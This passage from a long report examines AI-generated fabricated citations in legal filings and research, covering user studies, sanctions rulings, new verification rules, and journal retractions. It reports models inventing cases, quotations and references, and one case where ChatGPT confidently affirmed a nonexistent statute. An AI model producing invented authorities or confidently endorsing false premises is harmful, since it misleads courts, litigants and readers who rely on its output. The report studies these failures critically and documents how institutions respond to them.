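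People who use a commercial chatbot can't see its hidden states and can only ask it questions. Asking it whether a source is real is unreliable, as Schwartz's exchange about *Varghese* showed. Indirect questions can work better. Miao and Kearns cite research by Agrawal and colleagues in which a model gave inconsistent answers to follow-up questions about references it had made up.

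## Why readers and professionals fail to notice

Readers see the wording of a model's answer but not the probabilities behind it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well the wording and the probabilities indicate whether an answer is right. The study's 301 American participants judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which newer models have replaced.

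### What tone and length convey

In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table shows how often a right answer got a higher estimate than a wrong one, which would be 50% with guessing.

| Model | Type of question | Model's internal probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
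| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 78% | 59% |

Readers learned very little of what the models' calculations contained. Self-reported knowledge of the subject didn't seem to help. With GPT-3.5, both the people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% and everyone else misjudged the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average.

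Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may have contributed, because the researchers picked them to cover every level of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Someone used to a more reliable chatbot would expect a better score. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

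Another 179 people saw explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in stated confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging it. Across the three models, readers of long explanations ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time, compared with 57% for readers who saw only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

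People trusted an answer less when it was worded as "somewhat sure", and less still when it was worded as "not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. In those ratings, readers' estimates of whether an answer was correct were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

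Participants' own answers did not improve, though. When they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Readers who are warned that an answer is doubtful still need another source to check it against. They can usually look up a citation, so an honest "not sure" might help more in a legal brief than it did in this experiment.

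### Advice from a model and from a lawyer

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 288 lay people in the UK. They wrote 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, modelled on Reddit posts, and got short answers from ChatGPT-4o (since superseded) and three lawyers. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

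| Participants | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people who did not know the source | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 78 more who did not know the source | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| 50 people who knew the source | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People who didn't know the source preferred the model's advice by a quarter to half a point, while those who knew had no significant preference. Someone who opens ChatGPT for legal help knows where the answer comes from, so the second result is closer to ordinary use. It is not very reassuring, because knowing the source seems to have raised ratings of the lawyers' advice without lowering ratings of the model's. The evidence that knowing the source mattered is weak (p = 0.04), and different people took part in each condition.

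In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each text was to come from a lawyer. They ranked a lawyer's text above a model's 59% of the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to rely on.

Length can't explain why people preferred the model's answers to the lawyers', because the model's were shorter, averaging 124 words compared with 170. The model's answers were harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that people may have mistaken complexity for quality.

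They also didn't assess whether the advice was correct. In one of the traffic questions, a person asks about a parent's ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name as if the statute were real and said the section bans obstructing the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offence to breach a traffic order for a particular road. A reader who followed ChatGPT's answer would probably prepare a defence to the wrong offence.

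### Law students with and without AI

Professionals keep using these tools partly because they benefit a good deal from them. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 127 law students in autumn 2024. The trial tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that is now obsolete, and the 2024 version of Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval. Each student did six assignments of the kind that junior lawyers get, two with each tool and two without AI. Graders did not know which tool, if any, a student had used.

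The speed and quality figures below come from the working paper, as reported in LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). The counts of hallucinations, meaning made-up material in the finished work, come from Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved, in five of six assignments | – | 14–37% | 12–28% |
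| Gain in quality, in four of six assignments | – | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Hallucinations in all submitted work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

In the published version, the reported rise in productivity is 50% to 130% in five of the six assignments. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) report an earlier trial with GPT-4, which they describe as the first of its kind. It found similar gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality. The newer tools mostly improved clarity, organisation and professionalism, and o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Neither tool consistently made the work more accurate, and Vincent AI made it less accurate in one assignment. The students' writing therefore became more polished but not reliably more correct, which makes errors harder for a supervisor to spot.

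The hallucination counts are small. If every student finished, each condition produced 254 pieces of work, so at most 4.3% of those written with o1-preview contained a hallucination, compared with 1.6% of those written without AI. If the two conditions were equally prone to errors, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time. The difference between Vincent AI's three hallucinations and the unaided students' four is too small to be meaningful.

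The counts also cover only the fabrications left in the work the students handed in, so nobody can tell how many the tools generated or how many the students caught. The students had some training in the tools beforehand and no client or judge to answer to. They thought Vincent AI helped more with quality, although o1-preview produced the larger gains. OpenAI and the maker of Vincent AI gave the students free access but did not fund the trial.

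In a later trial with about 100 law students, using AI early on raised overall performance by nearly 60% and did not reduce the students' later grasp of the legal principles, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. This gives some reason to doubt that people who let a model draft for them will come to understand the law less well and so miss more of the model's errors. However, when all the students revised a memo with AI, the weaker memos improved and the stronger ones got worse.

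### How researchers treat references

Scientists were careless with references before language models existed. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 97 computing researchers, many of them students, and excluded three who had contradicted themselves. Of the remaining 94, 39 (41.5%) admitted that they had copied a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking it. The question was whether they had ever done this, and it did not mention AI, so the figure doesn't show how many researchers routinely paste in a model's references unchecked.

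The answers about AI are more encouraging. Of the 75 respondents who used AI tools, 65 said they always look up a reference that an AI tool supplies, even if it looks perfect. When a link or DOI is broken, 45 would assume the paper exists and search for it by hand, which is at least a check. Another 24 would discard the reference, and two would keep the citation and delete the DOI. However, 13 of the 75 had cited a paper that an AI tool suggested without reading the full text.

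Xu and colleagues warn that survey respondents may exaggerate their diligence. The group's separate audit provides some evidence of what researchers actually do. In it, 16 conference papers cited one article under the same wrong title, presumably because people had copied it from each other. The group also writes that AI users inserted more invalid citations than others did, but the survey results contain no such comparison.

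Peer reviewers check even less. Only seven of the 30 reviewers in the survey said they go through a reference list carefully, and 24 had never suspected a submission of containing fake references. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that peer review removes few fabricated references. In the survey, 91.5% of respondents held authors primarily responsible for the accuracy of citations, so most reviewers probably don't see checking them as their job.

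### What lawyers told the courts

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (September 2025) collects lawyers' excuses and apologies. Its reporters started from Charlotin's database and pulled the court records of dozens of cases in which a lawyer had offered a formal explanation.

The lawyers most often blamed an assistant. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file a brief had a paralegal draft it and did not review the draft carefully. A Florida lawyer, working for free in an unfamiliar area of law, hired a freelance paralegal, read the brief and filed it without looking at the cases. In Texas, a law clerk wrote the draft and, according to the lawyer, used AI without his knowledge. In each case the person who signed the document had read it, but reading a well-written draft does not reveal that a cited case does not exist. In *Mata* and *Withers*, too, one person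 drafted the document and another signed it.

Other lawyers described a check that failed or never happened. Lawyers in Michigan said their internet connection had gone down as a midnight deadline approached, and that they had lapsed in their usual verification. A Louisiana lawyer had verified her citations with Westlaw Precision, which includes AI-assisted research, when she should have used the plain database. One lawyer in Washington, DC, had used Lexis's AI tool since the previous summer without trouble and "would have highly recommended it". The lawyer ignored the tool's warning to double-check the citations.

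Some lawyers still miss fabricated cases because they don't know that language models can invent them. Schwartz said in 2023 that he hadn't known ChatGPT could do this, and a California lawyer whom an appeals court fined $10,000 in September 2025 gave much the same account. By then the risk was common knowledge. Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington, says in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that she is "surprised that people are still doing this when it's been in the news".

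All these lawyers were trying to avoid or reduce a penalty, so their explanations are weak evidence of what happened. There are also no comparable accounts from lawyers who were just as busy but did check.

### Whether rarer errors lead to less checking

The Washington lawyer's experience suggests a worry about better models. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* puts it this way: if AI is accurate often enough, people might stop checking it altogether. The harm would then fall more slowly than the fabrication rate. If $r$ is the share of a model's citations that are fabricated, and $c$ is the share of those that the user catches, the share that reaches a court or journal is

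$$H = r\,(1-c)$$

Suppose the share of citations that are false, $r$, falls from 10% to 1%, but users check less carefully, and the share of false citations they catch, $c$, falls from 90% to 20%. The share of all citations that are false and go uncaught, $H$, then falls only from 1% to 0.8%, even though the model produces false citations a tenth as often.

This effect is limited because $H$ can never exceed $r$. Once the fabrication rate drops below the old value of $H$, fewer false citations get through even if everyone stops checking. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate in the Thai test, a user who checked nothing would pass on about one false citation in 5,000.

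Checking less can even be a sensible response. If looking up a citation takes $10 of a lawyer's time and a missed fabrication costs $5,000, the penalty in *Mata*, checking saves money only when more than one citation in 500 is fabricated. Possible damage to the client and to the lawyer's reputation makes checking worthwhile at lower rates. More importantly, opening the case also shows whether it supports the claim, and unsupported claims were still common in the experiments where models could search. Someone who stops opening sources because they nearly always exist will miss those claims. This seems a more serious risk with current models than a return of invented cases.

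The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people skip checks most readily when they have a lot on their minds. Busy lawyers and authors with long reference lists are in that position.

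The kind of help people get when checking an answer also affects whether they notice errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers were true using a source document, selected passages from it or a language model's explanation. They missed more errors with the explanation. They didn't trust it more than the other aids, but it seemed to raise their trust in the AI that wrote the answers. The researchers suggest that trust and lax checking could reinforce each other. However, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the output was easy compared with doing the task unaided.

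These results make the argument plausible, because a model that is usually right should improve people's view of AI and make each check feel like wasted effort. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes studies in which users rejected a model's predictions even when it was much more accurate than people. Accountability probably matters too. Axios mentions a March 2026 paper on service workers, which found that they left AI output unchecked mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If so, a lawyer who fears a sanction might keep checking however good the model becomes.

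None of these studies varied how often a model fabricates citations and measured how often people then looked them up. The law student trial came closest, since its two tools left different numbers of hallucinations, but the published counts don't show which citations each student checked. A direct test would give lawyers the same drafting tool with different error rates and record which sources they open over several months. Counting missed fabrications instead would take too long. If one citation in 1,000 were false, a lawyer who wrote briefs with 30 citations each would encounter a false one about once in 33 briefs.

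## How courts, bars and lawmakers have responded

American lawyers had to check their citations long before ChatGPT came out. In federal court, Rule 11, which Judge Castel enforced in *Mata*, requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry whatever software or assistant produced the draft. Every state also has ethics rules for lawyers, most based on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA). They require competence and candour to the court, so a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of law to a judge, and must correct one made by mistake.

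Rule 11 has gaps. A party who wants an opponent sanctioned must first send the opponent the request and wait 21 days, and the opponent can avoid the requested sanction by withdrawing the filing in that time. A judge who acts without a party's request may have to find bad faith, as in *Mata*. The rule also doesn't cover motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Judges can fill these gaps with their inherent power to punish bad faith.

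In July 2024, the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 applied lawyers' ethics rules to generative AI. Lawyers don't have to become experts, but they need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and can't do. How thoroughly they must check the output to meet their duty of competence depends on the tool and the task. For court filings, the duty of candour requires them to review the output, including citations, and correct any errors. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026), the opinion also requires more than standard wording in a client agreement as consent to put the client's information into an AI tool, and lawyers must supervise a chatbot's work as they would a paralegal's. The opinion is advisory, and state courts and disciplinary bodies enforce their own rules.

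### Heavier penalties

In July 2025, *Johnson v. Dunn* broke with the small fines that followed *Mata*. Lawyers from Butler Snow, a large firm, were defending Alabama's former prisons chief against a prisoner's lawsuit. One of them had ChatGPT add citations to two motions, and nobody checked the citations. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and the judges in their other cases. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment were not working, given how many earlier cases she could cite. She did not sanction the firm, which already had a policy on AI. Because the motions concerned discovery, she relied on her inherent power to sanction the lawyers.

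In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. He had written the briefs himself, used ChatGPT to improve them and filed them without rereading them. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. The court said the lawyer responsible for a filing must personally read and verify every citation in it, whatever its source. It refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications. That refusal gives opponents a reason to check citations, which neither side did in *Withers*.

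Oregon's Court of Appeals set a price list in December 2025. It charged a Portland lawyer $500 for each of two fabricated citations and $1,000 for a fabricated quotation. With $c$ citations and $q$ quotations, the fine is

$$500c + 1000q$$

Oregon's federal court used the formula in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery, and arrived at $15,500 for 15 fabricated citations and eight fabricated quotations. In March 2026 the state court calculated a fine of at least $16,500 for another lawyer but capped it at $10,000 because he had adopted new checking procedures.

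ComplexDiscovery, in a trade article produced with AI assistance, attributes a reported total of $109,700 to several Oregon cases. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) gives figures for *Couvrette* alone that add up to about the same amount. A local lawyer had to pay 15% of the opponents' legal fees for the briefing, a little over $14,000, and the lead lawyer had to pay the rest, over $80,000. The fine was $15,500, so about 86% of the "record penalty" was compensation to the other side. The court also dismissed the claims with prejudice. ComplexDiscovery adds that the client may have helped generate the false material.

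The Sixth Circuit's $30,000 penalty, also from March 2026, came in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. Two lawyers had filed briefs with more than two dozen citations that were wrong, misrepresented or nonexistent. The judges fined each of them $15,000 and ordered them to pay the other side's fees and double costs. They wrote that smaller fines had not stopped such cases. The fines were also large because both lawyers had disciplinary records and refused to comply when the court ordered them to explain themselves. The judges made no finding that the lawyers had used AI, and relied on the same principle as the court in *Noland*.

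On November 24, 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had cited four nonexistent cases in a lawsuit against the city. When a federal judge ordered her to produce them, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that included none of them. At a hearing, she offered three other cases with different courts, years or names, and did not admit using AI until the judge asked. The judge fined her $7,500, none of which she had paid by her disciplinary hearing five months later.

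The disciplinary complaint against her covered five client matters, so her suspension doesn't show what penalty a lawyer would face for one bad brief. She also owed more than $647,000 in judgments, of which $625,000 was owed to former clients who had sued her for malpractice and about 1% was the AI fine.

Penalties also vary a lot between judges, especially for lawyers who sign someone else's work. The local lawyers in *Withers* and *Couvrette* had to pay. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but sanctioned only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility.

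Sanction orders can also spread the false citations that led to them. Judge Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion, marked as not to be cited, to his ruling in *Mata*. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis imported the opinion's full text and turned its citations into links. They removed the text within days and now put a warning above decisions that discuss invented cases.

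### *Ayinde* in England

On June 6, 2025, the High Court in London decided two cases together. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a homeless man was challenging his local council's failure to house him, and his barrister, Sarah Forey, had cited five cases that do not exist. She denied using AI. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

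The court listed its powers in rough order of severity. It can criticise a lawyer publicly, make the lawyer pay costs, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator or start proceedings for contempt of court. It can also refer deliberate deception to the police, since perverting the course of justice is a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The judges added that public criticism alone would rarely be a sufficient response to fake citations.

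The judges concluded that Forey had either deliberately invented the cases or used AI and lied about it, which was serious enough for contempt proceedings. They decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her training and supervision, and referred her to her regulator instead. They also referred the solicitors in both cases to their regulator.

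*Ayinde* goes further than most American rulings by calling for action from people who had no part in the filing. The judges said existing guidance on AI had not been enough and called for practical measures from leaders of the profession, such as the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms. At future hearings, the court would ask whether those leaders had done their part. This approach makes sense for lawyers, who usually work under someone, but it does little about self-represented litigants, who account for most of the entries in Lee's British collection.

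### Disclosure and verification

Individual American judges began issuing their own orders on AI in 2023, some of which require disclosure. In the Southern District of New York, Judge Broderick requires every party, with or without a lawyer, to disclose the use of generative AI in a filing (Yeary, 2026). Judge Wang's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025) is stricter. It requires every filing to include a certificate, signed by everyone who helped draft it, stating whether AI was used. If it was, they must also certify that a person checked the AI's text and that the citations are real.

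Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that the federal court for western North Carolina requires lawyers to certify that they did not use AI to prepare a brief. The order exempts AI built into standard research services such as Westlaw, the kind of product used to prepare the brief in *Farris*. By spring 2026, more than 300 federal and state judges required some form of disclosure, and ComplexDiscovery says no two of their rules were the same.

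The Supreme Court of Florida decided that such variety was itself a problem. In May 2026, *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) added a sentence under which anyone who signs a filing also represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule does not mention AI. It applies equally to lawyers and people representing themselves, and lists penalties from a reprimand to dismissal. A companion order bars Florida's lower courts from imposing their own rules on disclosing AI use or certifying accuracy.

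The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | What the filer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Represent that authorities exist and are accurately cited | In force since June 15, 2026 |
| Texas | Verify accuracy, including that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed in June 2026; Demir's October paper still calls it a proposal |
| California | Lawyers only: verify that authorities exist and are accurate | Proposed; second comment period closed August 6, 2026 |
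| Connecticut | Independently verify any citations, authorities and evidence that AI produced | Issued in June 2026 |
| Tenth Circuit | Certify that a person has verified all authorities and quotations | Applies from January 2027 |
| Judge Wang, Colorado | Certify use or non-use of AI, and accuracy if used | In force since December 1, 2025 |

The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) is clearer than Florida's rule about citations to real cases that don't support the point. If a brief gives a correct reference for *Malcolm* but wrongly says the case bans joint asbestos trials, a lawyer could argue that it is "accurately cited" under Florida's rule. The Texas text specifically mentions fabricated holdings. This difference could affect many cases. Demir notes that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October 2026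 involved a real authority that did not support the point. The Texas proposal doesn't cover genuine disputes about what a case means.

It also gives more protection for honest mistakes. Courts would have to presume good faith, keep penalties proportionate and, before dismissing a case, either try lesser sanctions or explain why those would not work. Neither text limits the promise about citations to what the signer knows or believes, although both limit other promises this way. A careful person who misses a false citation could therefore still break either rule.

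California's approach relies on professional discipline. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add comments to six existing rules. Comments guide how a rule is read but are not themselves grounds for discipline. One proposed comment would require lawyers to verify the authorities they cite to clients and other parties, as well as to courts. Almost all other rules cover only filings, so they would not apply to a fabricated case in a letter of advice. Another comment would direct managers to make reasonable efforts to set AI policies, much as the judges in *Ayinde* wanted.

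Violating the Connecticut rule can bring case-ending sanctions, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, posted its rule on November 20, 2026. The rule will let judges treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, decide the appeal against the offender or order payments, according to Henderson (2026) in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. Waiver fits the offense because the party loses the argument that the false citation supported but may keep the rest of the appeal.

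### Whether AI needs rules of its own

In 2023, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring a similar certificate, in which lawyers would state either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked all of its text. The Texas Lawbook published an argument that the certificate largely repeated existing duties and could lead to "satellite litigation", or side disputes about the certificate itself, such as a party demanding to know which sentences came from a model instead of answering them. The court dropped the proposal in 2024. Its 2026 fine over an AI-drafted brief, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, supports the view that the court already had the powers it needed.

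Rules that mention AI are also hard to keep current. Word processors, search engines and legal databases now contain language models, so a lawyer may not know whether they have used AI. Midpage, which sells AI legal research and so has an interest in the outcome, told the California bar that technology-specific advice belongs in guidance, which is easier to update than comments on the rules. Judge Fuentes, in Chicago, withdrew his AI order because he no longer found it necessary and thought it slightly burdensome.

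Supporters of special rules can point out that existing duties didn't stop lawyers from filing invented cases, and that many people without lawyers have never heard of Rule 11. With a certificate, they see the warning just before they file. The Eastern District of Texas first applied its rule to self-represented litigants and later announced plans to extend it to everyone, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. Disclosure could also help opponents and judges decide which filings to check first.

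That last benefit depends on truthful disclosure, which there is little reason to expect from careless people. At the computing conferences that Bienz and colleagues audited, no author of a paper with false references admitted using AI for citations, despite a disclosure rule. A promise that the authorities are real is more useful than a promise about software, because anyone can check it by looking up the case. Florida's rule gives the same warning as an AI certificate without requiring filers to say how they wrote the document. It adds little to a federal lawyer's duties, but it adds more for people without lawyers and for courts whose power to punish them was uncertain.

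### Companies that give legal advice to the public

Most of these rules concern the person who files a document. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, has acted against a provider, DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's and had not employed lawyers to assess its quality. In February 2025 the commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. Because this restriction applies to advertising claims, a similar order would not prevent a chatbot advertised without such claims from giving the same bad advice.

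In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois, ComplexDiscovery reports. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a claim against Nippon Life, and her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. She then used ChatGPT to draft and file 21 motions, eight notices and a subpoena. Nippon Life says answering them cost it about $300,000. It accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, abusing the court process and interfering with the settlement. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit.

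The claim about practising law is awkward because the rules on legal practice mainly protect clients from unqualified advisers, and the insurer was not the one being advised. A commentary from Stanford's CodeX centre treats the case as one of product liability, based on whether ChatGPT's design made the misuse possible. The court would then consider what a reasonably safe product would have done, such as warn that a settled case is closed, and would not have to decide whether a program can be a lawyer.

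S7263, a bill introduced in New York's Senate in 2025, proposed to make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that only a licensed professional may give, in law and several other fields. The owner could not have avoided liability by notifying users that they were talking to a machine.

Providers' terms put most of the responsibility on users. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services for tailored legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, although ChatGPT continued to answer legal questions. Anthropic's policy treats legal advice as a high-risk use and requires businesses that offer it to consumers through Claude to have a qualified professional review the output. Such terms may help a company defend itself, but few people with a court deadline read them, and people who use a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer have no professional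 to involve.

### AI in the judge's office

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI by its intended use. It classifies systems as high-risk if they are meant to help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to particular facts. Their makers must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The category excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments. It also excludes tools for lawyers and the public, so a chatbot that drafts a tenant's defence is not high-risk on this ground. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

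American judges also use these tools, and two withdrew rulings in 2025 after their staff had used them. In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University sent a survey to a random sample of 502 federal judges. Of the 112 who answered, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one daily or weekly. Nearly half said their court had offered no training. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output, according to Demir.

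### People who cannot afford a lawyer

Restrictions on legal chatbots would most hurt people with no other source of advice. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Their realistic alternative to a chatbot is often to guess or miss a deadline. A model that explains an eviction notice correctly nine times in ten could leave them better off, even though the same error rate would be unacceptable in a lawyer.

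But the tenth person may be worse off than if they had done nothing. Grant Saxena, in Nevada, lost the chance to file anything more in his case, and Nippon Life's complaint shows how an opponent can face costs too. In *Whiting*, the judges had to verify each citation themselves. A tenant or small business on the other side of such a case might not be able to pay for that work.

A rule that requires verification is also harder on people without lawyers, who may have neither a subscription to a commercial database nor the training to judge whether an opinion supports a point. In Florida they make the same promise as lawyers but are much less able to keep it. The good-faith presumption and the requirement for lesser penalties in the Texas proposal would therefore matter most to them.

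Banning chatbots from answering legal questions would block true answers as well as false ones, and it would be difficult to enforce because anyone can download an open model. Users would lose less under rules about the product. Regulators could demand evidence for claims of accuracy, as the FTC did, or require a legal chatbot to link each citation to its text. Links would not catch every unsupported citation, but requiring them would make companies that already have search tools responsible for preventing invented cases. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who use chatbots in court get better or worse results than similar people who don't, which is the most important missing evidence in this debate.

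### Whether penalties deter

*A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026), which covers cases up to December 2025, found strong growth in their number and suggested that penalties had so far been moderate. Pfefferkorn observed that the problem had persisted despite standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Langham (2026) wrote for Maryland's bar association that lawyers "have not heeded the warnings". The UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026.

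Case counts don't show whether the penalties work. The counts rose while the number of filings written with AI was probably rising too, and there might have been more cases without the penalties. Charlotin recorded a fall later in 2026, but his recent figures are incomplete, and the heavier penalties may not have caused it. According to Henderson, Charlotin credits better models and greater awareness of hallucinations, and sanctions may have contributed to that awareness.

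Counts of known cases vary by source. In early June 2026, according to the UNC Law Library, Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had marked 889 decisions with its warning and Westlaw 797. Penalty totals also vary. ComplexDiscovery reports at least $145,000 nationwide for the first quarter of 2026, but just four cases in the UIC Law Library's survey involved more than $225,000 in legal fees.

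Oregon's price list makes it possible to estimate the incentive. ComplexDiscovery suggests that a firm work out the fine if every citation in a brief were fabricated and compare it with the cost of checking. That overstates the risk, since most citations are real. Suppose checking a citation takes $10 of a lawyer's time, a share $r$ of the model's citations are fabricated, and the court penalises a fabrication with probability $p$. At $500 each, checking pays for itself only if

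$$500\,r\,p > 10$$

so $rp$ has to exceed 2%. At the 6.57% fabrication rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, the chance of a penalty would have to be above 30%. At the 1.23% rate of mid-2024 GPT-4o, the fine would not justify checking even if the court caught every fabrication. Legal fees change the result. The whole bill in *Couvrette* came to about $4,800 for each false citation or quotation, and at that price checking pays once $rp$ exceeds about 0.2%.

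Few lawyers make this calculation, and a larger fine would not have deterred those who trusted the tool or a colleague. Being caught doesn't always change behaviour either, as Kathleen Wilson's filings after the *Withers* hearing showed. One of the *Whiting* lawyers was suspended from a federal trial court for lying to it while the appeal was in progress.

Research on crime suggests that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the size of the punishment, as the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review. If that applies to lawyers, a court could deter more false citations by checking every brief than by doubling its fines. A researcher could test the effect of Oregon's schedule of fines by taking random samples of briefs filed before and after its introduction in December 2025, both there and in a neighbouring state without one, and checking every citation. This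 would also catch false citations that no judge noticed.

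## How journals, conferences and preprint servers have responded

Journals can correct or retract a paper, but they can't fine its author. A retracted paper stays online with a notice that readers should no longer rely on it. Journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the papers in which an audit by Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references, according to *谁的锅？* ("Whose Fault?"), an article by two Chinese science writers (李 and 梅, 2026). Publishers had acted on about 45 of the papers by May 2026, when the audit came out.

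The table gives four well-known cases from journals and two from reports for governments.

| Publication | Who raised the problem | Outcome | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary in *PNAS* | The journal | Retracted July 2026 | 9 months |
| Paper on fertility in Hong Kong | Social media users | Retracted December 2025 | 2 months |
| Editorial in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* | Retraction Watch publicised it | Retracted November 2026 | 6 months |
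| Article in *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* | Commenters on PubPeer | None by November 2026 | 12 months |
| US "MAHA" health report | Journalists at NOTUS | Corrected May 2025 | 1 week |
| Deloitte report for the Australian government | A university researcher | Corrected October 2025, partial refund | 3 months |

### Four journal articles

The *PNAS* commentary, by Iftach Shaked and Dan Frenkel, was about immune tissue in the ageing brain. They had the PubMed numbers of their sources, used Microsoft Copilot to turn them into formatted references, and did not check the results. Most of the dozen or so references match nothing in public databases. Ordinary reference software looks up each number, but a language model may invent the details, as Claude did with the link in *Concord Music*.

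The authors say they started from real papers. If that is true, a correction could have restored the references. *PNAS* retracted the commentary anyway, partly because the authors had also used AI to make a figure, which the journal forbids.

The Hong Kong paper's first author was a doctoral student, and its corresponding author was Paul Yip, a professor at the University of Hong Kong. Yip asked the journal to retract the paper and left his post as an associate dean. The university said the student would go through its disciplinary procedure.

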